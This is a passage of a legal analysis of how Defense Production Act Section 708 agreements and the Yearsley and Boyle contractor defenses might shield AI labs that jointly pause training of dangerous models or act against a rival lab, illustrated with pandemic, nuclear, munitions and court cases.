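The defense applies to any civil or criminal case under the federal antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State", so it covers treble damages, prison sentences and suits by state attorneys general. It also appears to cover injunctions, because a suit for an injunction is a civil action. Section 707, by comparison, mentions only damages and penalties.

It is still a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit, although officials sometimes call it an immunity. Steptoe's *DOJ Antitrust Approval of DOE Defense Production Act Consortium Agreements* warns that it "falls short of absolute immunity" and that the agencies' approval does not change this. A company has to prove all of the following:

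- It acted to develop or carry out an agreement that the President initiated.
- It complied with Section 708, the regulations and the terms of the agreement.
- Its conduct was specified in the approved agreement or plan, or was within its scope. (This does not apply to conduct while developing the agreement.)
- The President or a designated official authorized and actively supervised the agreement or plan.

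Congress added the supervision requirement in 1991. A company could therefore follow every rule and still lose its protection if officials stopped supervising, the same risk the title insurers faced in *Ticor*.

Even if the company proves everything on the list, the plaintiff can defeat the defense by showing that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws." The statute does not define this phrase. It more plausibly refers to using the agreement as cover for something else, such as fixing prices, than to any intention to restrain competition. Companies need the defense mainly when they restrain competition on purpose, so under the broader reading it would rarely protect anyone.

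The Attorney General or the sponsoring official can modify or end an agreement at any time. Companies then immediately lose protection for later conduct that the government no longer approves, but they keep the defense for what they have already done. The next administration could therefore withdraw a lab's protection partway through a long pause.

Section 708 also protects companies while they negotiate, even if the negotiations fail. This protection is close to the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested, except that Section 708 would require officials to attend and keep a transcript.

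### The breach-of-contract defense

Section 708 has a separate, narrower defense for broken contracts. A company must show that the breach was "caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. It must also do what it can to limit the other party's losses. Section 708 does not define "emergency", so it is unclear whether the President must have declared one.

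Neither defense covers torts, computer crime or patent infringement. Section 707 probably would not cover them either, because a company that joins a voluntary agreement is not obeying an order.

### Pandemic supplies

Agencies seldom make these agreements. Of the agencies that GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed for *Defense Production Act* (2025), only FEMA had made a new agreement since 2018.

FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) let companies share information about demand for medical supplies, coordinate production and decide together how to allocate scarce supplies around the country. Competitors who did this on their own would risk a charge of dividing up the market. FEMA announced a public meeting on May 12, 2020, received 34 comments and published the agreement on August 17.

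Companies could not begin working together until FEMA activated a plan of action for a particular need. FEMA published the first plan, for protective equipment, on December 8, 2020, almost seven months after its first announcement (Federal Register, 2020).

FEMA kept the final say over what the companies did. Companies generally gave sensitive business data to FEMA, which would combine and anonymize it before passing it on. Companies could share data directly only when necessary and under close supervision. A company could leave on 15 days' notice, and FEMA could remove one at any time. According to the Federal Register (2021), the agreement was due to end on August 17, 2025, unless the government extended it.

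### Nuclear fuel

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies because the United States depended heavily on foreign uranium and enrichment. The Department of Energy reasoned that by signing the order, the President had "effectively made" a finding of a threat. The challenges it cited included the global race to dominate AI. If an implied finding is enough, the requirement is easy to meet, but a company would be safer with an explicit finding.

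The resulting consortium first met on October 23, 2025, according to the Department of Energy. The department published a draft agreement on November 17 and allowed one week for comments. The Justice Department's finding appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on December 19.

An updated agreement followed in April 2026, with three plans of action. They cover the supply of material, from mining to enrichment; making, using and recycling fuel; and workforce, supply chains and finance (Federal Register, 2026). Officials can also offer the consortium forward contracts or guarantees, so that new fuel plants have buyers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE-NE’s newest fuel consortium includes defense from antitrust laws*. The Justice Department promised continued monitoring in *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary*.

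The draft agreement required members to attend at least 75 percent of scheduled meetings. According to Haynes Boone, a company that did not participate could be suspended or removed from the consortium after notice and a chance to appeal. The draft's summary does not describe any power for the other members to stop doing business with that company.

The consortium does much of its work in private. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements* (2026) lists a series of short online meetings in March 2026, all closed to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Section 708 requires the government to publish notice of a closed meeting within ten days, but this notice appeared on April 9, more than five weeks after the earliest meeting it lists.

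Unless an earlier notice exists, a plaintiff could cite the delay as evidence of poor supervision. The companies would answer that the department was responsible for publishing the notice and that the defense depends on their own compliance. That answer seems right, but companies relying on Section 708 would be wise to check that officials complete the required paperwork.

### Munitions

On June 11, 2026, President Trump found that bottlenecks in making munitions may threaten the national defense. Presidential Determination 2026-15 delegated to the Secretary of War the power to make voluntary agreements, subject to the usual consultation and approval (Federal Register, 2026). The determination covers only the first two steps and does not protect any particular conduct by munitions makers.

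Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, wanted to bring competing suppliers together to discuss shared problems. For example, 10 to 12 companies were interested in making solid rocket motors, and the Pentagon wanted to work out how best to approach that market. Other topics could include materials, electronics and parts certification. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026), Cadenazzi said Section 708 agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude." A plaintiff trying to prove an unlawful purpose could quote that remark.

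Cadenazzi told an audience in Washington that it took nine months to get this far, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the agreements would add to the administration's existing work with contractors. The Pentagon had apparently not announced an agreement under the determination by early December.

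### An agreement to stop training certain models

Published proposals to use the DPA for AI tend to discuss the Act as a whole. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists it among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also considers it as a tool for governing AI. At least one writer on AI policy has pointed to Section 708 as a way to make a joint pause lawful, but there seems to be no detailed public plan for doing so. The members of Congress who took up the problem in 2026 drafted new exemptions.

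In the second test case, the joint halt and boycott, officials may have brought the labs together before consulting the Attorney General. If so, Section 708 would probably not protect those early talks, and the officials would have to start over with a presidential finding. The labs could suggest the idea, but the government would have to initiate the agreement. Lab B would look for evidence that the labs had drafted it themselves and then obtained a government signature.

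The finding would not be difficult to make, because the statute requires only that conditions "may" pose a direct threat, and judges rarely second-guess a President on national defense. The President could cite models that might help an attacker disable power grids or build a biological weapon. The President could then delegate the work to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of Commerce.

It is less clear whether Section 708 allows an agreement to stop training models. The section's heading still refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", and a halt expands neither capacity nor supply. The pandemic and nuclear agreements and the munitions determination were all meant to get more of something to the people who needed it. The Energy Department's 2025 rules still say that its agreements are for developing preparedness programs and expanding production.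 Critics already think that presidents stretch the Act too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects to "an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

The labs' best argument rests on a 2009 change to the text. Until then, agreements had to help defend the country through preparedness programs and by expanding production beyond essential civilian needs. Congress deleted that wording, so an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense." The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and an agreement not to build a model that could attack infrastructure fits it reasonably well. "Preparedness" could also include time to repair vulnerable software before such a model exists.

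The labs have the stronger argument, since a heading cannot normally override the text beneath it and Congress removed the words that would have hurt their case. A halt would still be a new use of a law about supplying the country's defense, and no court has approved one. Their case would be stronger if the halt were tied to specific defensive work, such as patching military networks, and ended when that work was done.

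The Attorney General would next have to explain why a less restrictive arrangement would not be enough. A lab that paused alone might lose ground to the others, which is a good reason for an agreement. A halt on all large training runs would be hard to justify if the danger came only from models with certain hacking abilities. The agreement's members would also have to be reasonably representative of the industry, and three large labs could not easily claim to represent small developers or those that release their models openly.

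Such an agreement would be weaker than many supporters of a pause want. Under the Energy Department's rules (published in the eCFR), any company may withdraw by giving written notice. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a lab could leave whenever it saw an advantage. The other labs would at least know it had left and could decide whether to resume their own work.

The process is also slow enough that a lab could finish training a dangerous model before an agreement takes effect. The pandemic agreement took about three months from the first public notice, even in an emergency, and the nuclear agreement took almost seven months from the President's order.

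A halt under Section 708 also requires the Attorney General's cooperation, which the Schiff bill would not. The labs would have struggled to get that cooperation in autumn 2026 because the administration was hostile to an exemption.

### Denying services to Lab B

If the approved plan of action covered only the halt, the labs would have no defense under Section 708 for cutting off Lab B.

The plan might instead tell members not to sell computing power or model access to any developer still doing the prohibited training. Section 708 does not expressly forbid this, and the defense covers "any action" that the plan specifies. The labs could point out that a halt achieves little if Lab B can carry on with computing power rented from them. They could also cite the pandemic agreement, under which allocating scarce supplies meant some customers might get less.

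Lab B would reply that an agreement is hardly voluntary if its members can shut down a company for refusing to join. The pandemic agreement allocated supplies according to need and imposed no penalty for staying out. Congress gave the President a separate power to allocate services under Title I and restricted its use in the civilian market. Lab B could argue that officials should not avoid those restrictions by having Lab B's competitors allocate services instead. Section 708 also requires the Attorney General and the FTC chair to protect competition while they monitor an agreement.

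If the plan were worded as a refusal to serve Lab B because it had not signed, it would look like punishment, and the Attorney General would have trouble finding that nothing less anticompetitive would work. A refusal to supply computing for a defined kind of training, whoever asked for it, would be easier to defend. Lab B could then keep buying services for its other work and train other models without joining the agreement. An independent official should decide whether a particular project fell under the ban, because otherwise the labs would be judging their own competitor.

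A plan like that would give the labs a plausible but uncertain defense to Lab B's antitrust claims. If emails showed that a lab had supported the ban mainly to take Lab B's customers, Lab B would argue that the lab acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. A judge might decide that selfish motives do not matter if the lab did exactly what the plan required, but the lab could have to wait until trial to find out.

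Lab B could also sue Lab A for breaking its computing contract. Lab A would need to show that it ended the service during an emergency, that carrying out the plan was the main cause, and that it did what it could to limit Lab B's losses. Giving Lab B time to move its data and permitted work to another provider would help. If a judge found no emergency, Lab A could win the antitrust case and still owe damages for breaking the contract.

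## The Yearsley defense: doing what a federal contract requires

A lab might instead act against a rival under an ordinary federal contract, with no DPA order or voluntary agreement. Federal contractors have a defense, called the Yearsley defense after a 1940 case, for work that the government validly authorized and directed. It covers torts, which the DPA may not cover. But a lab could use it only if the government directed the particular act that hurt the rival and had the legal power to authorize it.

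### Dikes on the Missouri River

Under a 1927 act of Congress, the federal government hired the W. A. Ross Construction Company to make the Missouri River easier to navigate. The company built dikes that pushed the current toward the Nebraska shore, where the Yearsleys owned a farm, and the river washed away about 95 acres of their land. The company also sped up the erosion by running the paddle wheels of its steamboats near one of the dikes. The Yearsleys sued the company for damages and won at trial, but lost on appeal.

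In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yearsley v. Ross Const Co* (1940), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the company owed nothing because it had valid authority from the government and had not exceeded it. When courts had held government agents liable for injuring someone, the agents had either exceeded their authority or never validly received it.

The authority was valid because Congress had the constitutional power to improve the river and used it in the 1927 act. The government could lawfully redirect the current, and it contracted with the company to do so.

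The company had also stayed within its authority, since nobody disputed that the government had authorized and directed all its work in the riverbed. The appeals court had found that the paddle wheels did no more than "hasten the inevitable," so they made no difference.

The Yearsleys could still seek payment from the government, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Hughes did not decide whether the erosion was a taking. If it was, the government had implicitly promised to pay, and the Yearsleys could sue it in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the United States.

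Lab B might not have that option. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate during the First World War, and a buyer lost a valuable contract as a result. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. If the Pentagon took over the computing capacity that Lab B was renting, the same reasoning could leave Lab B without compensation. Lab B could argue that Lab A should pay instead, but the Supreme Court has not made the Yearsley defense depend on whether the plaintiff can recover from someone else.

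### The Navy's text messages

The Navy hired an advertising agency, Campbell-Ewald, to recruit sailors by text message. The messages were supposed to go only to young adults who had agreed to receive them. The agency's subcontractor sent them to more than 100,000 people, including Jose Gomez, who was almost 40 and said he had never agreed. Gomez sued under a federal law that allows $500 for each unwanted message, or up to three times as much for a willful violation.

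In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contractor has no Yearsley protection if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions, as Gomez alleged. The Navy had approved the campaign and the wording of the message, but this approval did not protect Campbell-Ewald if it had ignored the Navy's limits on who should receive the message.

The Court also rejected the idea that the defense covers only property damage from public works such as dikes. Many courts had misconstrued *Yearsley* before that ruling, according to Sher and Vogel's *The Supreme Court's Recent Confirmation that Yearsley Derivative Sovereign Immunity Extends Beyond* (2016). An AI lab with a federal contract for software or computing services can therefore raise the defense too.

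In Campbell-Ewald, the advertising agency had allegedly disobeyed the Navy, so the Court did not have to decide whether a contractor is immune when it obeys an illegal instruction.

### Detainee labor in Colorado

GEO Group, a private prison company, runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, under a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GEO required detainees to clean the common areas without pay. According to Oyez's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, those who refused first lost privileges such as television and telephone calls, and could eventually spend up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO also paid detainees $1 a day for voluntary jobs such as cooking and laundry.

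Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued GEO in October 2014. He claimed that the cleaning policy violated a federal ban on forced labor and that the $1 wage unjustly enriched the company under Colorado law. The case grew into two class actions covering about 60,000 detainees (Atkinson, 2026, *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*).

GEO replied that ICE had authorized and directed both policies. The trial judge disagreed, finding that nothing in the contract instructed GEO to adopt them and that the company had developed them on its own. GEO appealed immediately, arguing that *Yearsley* gave it a share of the government's immunity and therefore a right to avoid a trial.

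In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against GEO. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if the government's authorization was lawful and the contractor stayed within it, so a contractor that invokes the case is arguing that it obeyed the law. *Yearsley* is therefore a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit, so GEO had to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

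GEO had called its protection "derivative sovereign immunity", a term that many lower courts also used. Kagan rejected the term because the government's immunity belongs to the government alone. In 1911, the Court had held that a state agent that flooded someone's land did not share the state's immunity, although the agent could defend itself by proving it had lawful authority. Two later opinions had used the word "immunity" in connection with *Yearsley*, but Kagan considered this loose language.

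The Justice Department supported Menocal on this point, even though GEO was working for ICE. The government's lawyers may therefore not back a lab's view of the defense, even if the lab is helping the government.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that *Yearsley* provides a defense, not an immunity, but objected to the judge-made doctrine that allows some immediate appeals. Congress has set its own exceptions and authorized the Court to add others by formal rule. Thomas would not extend the doctrine to any new type of order.

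Justice Samuel Alito thought the majority's test was too simple. Qualified immunity, which protects many public officials, often depends on whether the official broke the law, but officials can appeal immediately when a judge denies it. Alito would have asked whether an early appeal was necessary to protect an important constitutional or public interest. He found no such interest here, although he accepted that lawsuits could make contractors somewhat more timid in serving the government.

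Courts still haven't settled whether contractors can ever claim qualified immunity themselves, as Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) points out. The Supreme Court denied it to private prison guards in 1997 but allowed it for a private lawyer working temporarily for a city in 2012. Qualified immunity probably wouldn't help Lab A much, because officials mostly use it against claims that they violated someone's constitutional rights, and Lab B would sue under antitrust, contract or tort law.

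### Litigation costs and settlement

Before *Menocal*, several federal appeals courts let contractors appeal as soon as a trial judge rejected a Yearsley defense. The appeal could pause the case, sometimes for years. A contractor whose defense is rejected must now go to trial or settle.

Law360 expects the change to encourage more lawsuits, give plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks, and lead contractors to charge the government more for risky work. Mann, in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal*, doubts that the ruling will much change the existing understanding of early appeals, though he thinks it shows detainees at other facilities how to sue.

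The effect probably depends on how clear the contract is. A trial judge can still dismiss a claim before trial if the documents leave no real dispute about what the government directed. A contractor with an ambiguous contract is worse off because the judge may need a trial to find out what officials wanted. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) notes that a contractor can still ask the trial judge to certify an early appeal, but judges rarely agree, and the judge in GEO's case saw no reason to certify one.

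In a long lawsuit, discovery might harm Lab A more than the legal fees would. Lab B's lawyers could demand Lab A's emails with the Pentagon and question its executives about who first suggested the plan. Lab A might pay a lot to avoid that, even if it expected to win.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

CACI, a Virginia company, supplied civilian interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In 2008, former detainees sued it over their torture there in 2003 and 2004. CACI claimed the government's immunity, and when the trial judge rejected that claim, it tried to appeal. The Fourth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, dismissed the appeal because it came too early. CACI (2019) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether such appeals are allowed. The Court later answered that question in *Menocal*.

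In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring to torture and cruelly treat three of the men. It awarded each of them $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict, 2–1, on March 12, 2026, and rejected CACI's claim to immunity because the United States had not authorized the torture, according to Courthouse News. Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* (2026) explains that a contractor had to show that the government authorized the specific conduct, not just that the conduct fell under the "thematic umbrella" of an interrogation contract. CACI also argued that its interrogators were really working for the military, but the evidence showed that the company had kept practical control of them through an on-site manager.

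The verdict was later thrown out for a reason unrelated to contractors. The detainees had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under that statute. On August 28, the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the case dismissed. It also dismissed CACI's request for reimbursement from the United States, since CACI no longer owed anything.

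The detainees have asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, the Center for Constitutional Rights announced on November 30 in *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). By the center's count, the case has survived more than 25 motions to dismiss and gone through seven appeals.

The March opinion is no longer a precedent, but the Fourth Circuit had already used the "thematic umbrella" reasoning in a 2014 case about burn pits on military bases, and that decision still stands. CACI's escape would do little to protect an American lab, because an American rival could sue under antitrust law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or state law without needing the Alien Tort Statute.

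### Moving a case from state to federal court

The Yearsleys filed their lawsuit in a Nebraska state court, and the case moved to federal court. Companies often want such a move because federal judges serve for life, while many state judges stand for local election. The move matters mainly for state-law claims, since plaintiffs must bring Sherman Act claims in federal court.

The federal officer removal statute allows the move in suits against federal officials and private parties that were helping them. It grew out of an 1833 law that protected customs officers after South Carolina began prosecuting them for enforcing federal law, and it covers state prosecutions as well as civil suits. A private company must show three things:

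- It was "acting under" a federal officer, for example by helping the officer carry out a government task.
- The lawsuit is "for or relating to" an act under the authority of a federal office.
- It has a "colorable" federal defense, meaning a plausible one that need not succeed in the end. The Yearsley defense can serve this purpose.

In 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to show that a lawsuit relates to federal work. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, had sued Chevron in state court over coastal damage, including damage from oil drilling during the Second World War, when a predecessor of Chevron was refining aviation gasoline for the military. The appeals court sent the case back to state court because the refining contract did not specify how the company should obtain its crude oil.

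The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026), with Alito not taking part. Thomas wrote that a company need not show that its federal duties required or strictly caused the conduct in dispute, only that the connection is more than "tenuous, remote, or peripheral." Chevron met this standard because it had refined much of the oil from the field into military fuel and the government had pressed it to produce more. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have required the federal work to be a cause of the conduct, but thought Chevron had met that stricter test.

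The Court assumed that Chevron had been acting under a federal officer, because nobody disputed it. The ruling therefore would not have helped Tyson Foods, which failed to move its Covid-19 cases to federal court because officials had only encouraged it to keep its plants open. A lab that acts on a phone call would probably have the same problem, but it would have a much better chance with a signed Pentagon contract, especially one that dealt with the rival.

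Moving the case to federal court does not decide its outcome. Chevron's contract did not specify how to drill for oil. That did not prevent removal, but under *Yearsley*, Chevron would have to show that the government had authorized and directed the drilling methods themselves. The federal judge would also still apply Louisiana law to the parish's claims.

### A contract to "degrade" Lab B's program

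Suppose a Pentagon contract pays Lab A to "degrade" Lab B's program for training a certain model and lets Lab A choose how. Lab A ends Lab B's computing service, persuades another cloud company to refuse Lab B's business, and breaks into Lab B's systems to corrupt a training run.

Lab A would argue that it did what the government wanted. Harming Lab B was the purpose of the contract, whereas the erosion of the Yearsleys' farm was only a side effect. Contractors also have to make some decisions themselves, and the construction company kept its defense despite using paddle wheels.

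Lab B has the stronger Yearsley defense. In Yearsley, the government directed the construction company to build dikes in a particular place, and that work caused the erosion. The word "degrade" describes a result and leaves Lab A to choose how to achieve it. ICE hired GEO to run a detention center and the military hired CACI to question prisoners, but that did not mean the government had directed the methods the companies used.

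Courts in California may be even stricter. In *Cabalce v. Thomas E. Blanchard & Associates* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers the state considered a contractor that disposed of seized fireworks in Hawaii, where an explosion killed five workers. The court wrote that *Yearsley* covers only contractors that had no discretion over the design of the work and completely followed the government's specifications. The fireworks contractor had drawn up its own disposal plan, so it did not qualify. A lab that designed its own campaign against a rival would be in a similar position.

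Lab A could improve its chances by asking the Pentagon to spell out each step in the contract. A written instruction to end Lab B's service by a certain date would leave little doubt about what the government directed. If Lab A instead sent officials a plan and they did not object, a court would probably treat the choices as Lab A's own.

### Authority that an agency does not have

More detailed instructions would not help Lab A if the Pentagon had no power to give them. Lab A would need to identify a statute that authorizes the Pentagon to pay one American company to weaken another, much as the 1927 act authorized the river project.

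If there is such a statute, the Pentagon may be able to authorize conduct that state law treats as a tort, because valid federal law prevails over state law. Lab A would then have a real defense if Lab B sued it for interfering with its business. (Federal law can also displace state tort claims under a separate contractor defense.) *Yearsley* is less certain to excuse Lab A from its own promise to provide computing service, because the construction company in that case had promised the Yearsleys nothing.

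An agency cannot validly authorize what a federal statute forbids, because its powers come from Congress. Lab A might point out that Hughes asked only whether the work was "within the constitutional power of Congress", and that Congress could legalize an intrusion into Lab B's systems. But Congress had approved the river project, and it has made most such intrusions a crime. *Menocal* makes Lab A's argument harder to sustain, because Kagan wrote that the protection ends when a contractor acts "under an illegal authorization".

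Some federal statutes make exceptions for government work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, does not prohibit lawfully authorized activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. If such an exception covered a contractor, Lab A would have broken no federal law by entering Lab B's systems, and the authorization could be valid. Otherwise, the contract would not make the intrusion lawful.

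Antitrust law is less settled. In *Name.Space* and *Byers*, appeals courts protected companies from antitrust claims because agreements with federal agencies called for the restraint. Lab B could now argue that *Menocal* undermines those rulings, since a contractor does not share the government's immunity. Lab A could reply that the two courts decided how far antitrust law reaches into federal programs, a question the justices did not consider in *Menocal*. Either way, those rulings probably would not protect Lab A's approach to the other cloud company, because the contract did not require that approach.

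A mistake about the Pentagon's authority could be expensive for a contractor. Section 707 protects a company that obeys an invalid order, but the Yearsley defense has no equivalent protection, and Kagan did not suggest an exception for a contractor that honestly believed its instructions were lawful. If the Pentagon wanted Lab A to cut off Lab B's computing, Lab A would therefore be safer with a formal DPA order than with a contract, even if both required the same thing.

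## The Boyle defense: when federal law displaces state tort claims

Federal contractors can also raise a defense based on preemption. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a company that built something to the government's specifications can sometimes defeat a state tort claim over the design. This defense depends on a conflict between state law and a decision by federal officials, rather than on whether the contractor had valid authority to act, as the Yearsley defense does. The Boyle defense could help a lab against some of a rival's claims, but not against the federal ones.

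### The helicopter hatch

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outward, as the military had specified, and water pressure could hold it shut. As Clark (2017) recounts in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, the government and the officials who approved the design were immune from suit, so Boyle's father sued the manufacturer under state law. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court ruled for the company.

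The Supreme Court recognized the company's defense by a 5–4 vote and sent the case back for another look at the evidence. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that no statute protected contractors from such suits, but wrote that judges may replace state law with a federal rule in a few areas of "uniquely federal interests." The Court had already put the government's own contracts and the liability of federal officials in that category. Scalia added contractors' liability for their work under procurement contracts, because it affects the same interest in "getting the Government's work done."

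State law must also conflict significantly with that interest. Scalia used the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 to identify the conflict. The Act lets people sue the United States for many torts by its employees, but not for their policy judgments, which it calls discretionary functions. Choosing a hatch is such a judgment, since it may trade some safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could make manufacturers pay for that choice, manufacturers would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for a decision that Congress had protected from lawsuits.

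The Court therefore held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the company, considered the feature in dispute. Without the third, a company could protect itself by not disclosing a danger that might make it lose the contract.

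In Scalia's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law, so state law still applies. The defense also generally doesn't cover a stock product that the government ordered without caring about the feature that caused the injury.

### A rule that Congress had not enacted

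Congress had considered but not passed a bill to protect contractors. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought this should have settled the matter: "We are judges not legislators, and the vote is not ours to cast." Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting separately, was willing to let judges make federal rules in some cases, but thought Congress was better equipped to balance the efficiency of a huge government program against the rights of injured people.

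Many scholars agreed with the dissenters, and some were surprised that Scalia, who usually opposed judge-made law, had written the opinion. Clark, a law professor who once clerked for Scalia, quotes one critic who called the decision a "breathtaking" example of judicial activism. Another critic pointed out that Scalia later refused to make a similar federal rule about law firms that had advised failed banks, and that he wrote then that legislatures should weigh the considerations behind such a rule.

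Clark defends the result on other grounds. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not tax the Second Bank of the United States, because states may not burden the operations of valid federal laws. Private investors held 80 percent of the bank's stock, so this constitutional rule protected a largely private business carrying out a federal program. Clark argues that a tort judgment over a hatch the military chose burdens federal law in a similar way, and that judges can reach that conclusion without inventing a rule.

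Clark's reasoning is a sounder basis for the defense than Scalia's, but it might protect a lab less. Congress plainly authorized the military to buy helicopters, but a lab would have to find a law authorizing the military to buy an attack on an American company.

### Agent Orange after the settlement

The chemical companies that settled with Vietnam veterans in 1984 faced new lawsuits from veterans whose illnesses appeared after the settlement fund stopped accepting claims in 1994. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for the companies in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008), applying a version of the Boyle test that is generous to contractors.

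The veterans blamed dioxin, a toxic by-product of making one of the herbicide's two ingredients. The contracts specified the mixture and its purity, but they did not specify a manufacturing process or limit dioxin. A German company used a slower process at lower temperatures that left little or no dioxin. The veterans argued that the American companies could have used that process and still fulfilled their contracts, much as the air-conditioner manufacturer could add a safety feature.

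The judges found enough evidence for this argument to go to a jury, but still ruled for the companies because the Army had reviewed the toxicity of a closely related herbicide and the government had then kept ordering such herbicides. At a meeting in Maryland in April 1963, officials had concluded that the military's use of the related herbicide posed "no health hazard". The court held that reordering a product with knowledge of its relevant defects counts as approving a precise specification. It had reached the same conclusion in 1993 about a parachute cable that the Air Force reordered after learning that the cable tended to corrode.

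The companies had suggested some of the specifications. The Second Circuit did not hold this against them, because the Army had seriously reviewed the suggestions and made the final decision. Approval without substantive review would not have been enough.

The companies had also known that dioxin could give factory workers liver damage and chloracne, a severe skin disease. But the court required them to disclose only dangers "substantial enough to influence the military decision". Officials already knew about the skin problems, and the judges saw no evidence that the companies had known of a cancer risk.

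### Refilled holes in New Orleans

Courts have also applied the Boyle test to services. In 1999 the Army Corps of Engineers hired Washington Group International to clear an industrial site beside a New Orleans canal. The company dug out buried structures and refilled the holes. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, floodwater broke through the levees in two places near the site, and property owners claimed that the company had filled the holes poorly, letting water seep under the levees.

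The Corps exchanged drafts with the company, rejected one proposal as too expensive and approved detailed work plans. Yet the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, found the specifications too vague in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010). The Corps had required clean fill and told the company to compact it in layers. It had not specified what the fill should consist of, how dense it had to be or which machine to use, and it had waived any testing.

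The company replied that the Corps had deliberately kept its instructions general, and that this choice was itself a government decision. The judges called the result of that argument "an absurdity", because an agency could then protect everything a contractor chose to do by saying it had meant to be vague. In their view, the defense amounts to a claim that "the Government made me do it."

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the defense extends beyond the military. The Third Circuit applied it to a nonmilitary ambulance in 1993, but the Ninth Circuit has limited it to military equipment.

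Federal appeals courts have given contractors in war zones a much broader defense. The Tort Claims Act also preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. In a 2009 case about Abu Ghraib prison, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that state tort law should not apply on a battlefield at all. It held that federal law preempts a claim if the contractor was integrated into combatant activities over which the military kept command authority. The Fourth Circuit adopted this rule in its 2014 burn-pit decision.

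### The Bagram bombing

Ahmad Nayeb, a former member of the Taliban, had a night-shift job in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, the largest American base in Afghanistan. He worked for a subcontractor of Fluor Corporation, which provided support services at the base. The Army knew about his past when it approved him for the job. Its "Afghan First" policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and the Army hoped to bring former fighters back into Afghan society.

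Fluor was supposed to keep workers like Nayeb in constant view whenever they were away from their work sites. According to Oyez's *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation*, Nayeb probably built a bomb vest while working alone, using tools from the base, including an electrical meter he did not need for his job. On November 12, 2016, he skipped the bus off the base, saying he had to attend a class, and walked around unescorted for 53 minutes.

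Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted Nayeb near the start of a Veterans Day race. Nayeb set off the vest, killing three soldiers and two civilians and wounding 17 people. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a far greater tragedy, and that Fluor's complacency and poor supervision were the main contributing factor in the attack.

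Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The trial judge and the Fourth Circuit ruled for the company under the battlefield rule, which applied even if Fluor had violated the military's instructions.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule, 6–3, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas found no statute or constitutional provision that expressly barred the suit. *Boyle* did not bar it either, because that defense protects a contractor only when the government has told it to do "the very thing that is the subject of the claim." The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised or lend him unnecessary tools. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract. He added that even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, it can do so only when the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's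 own.

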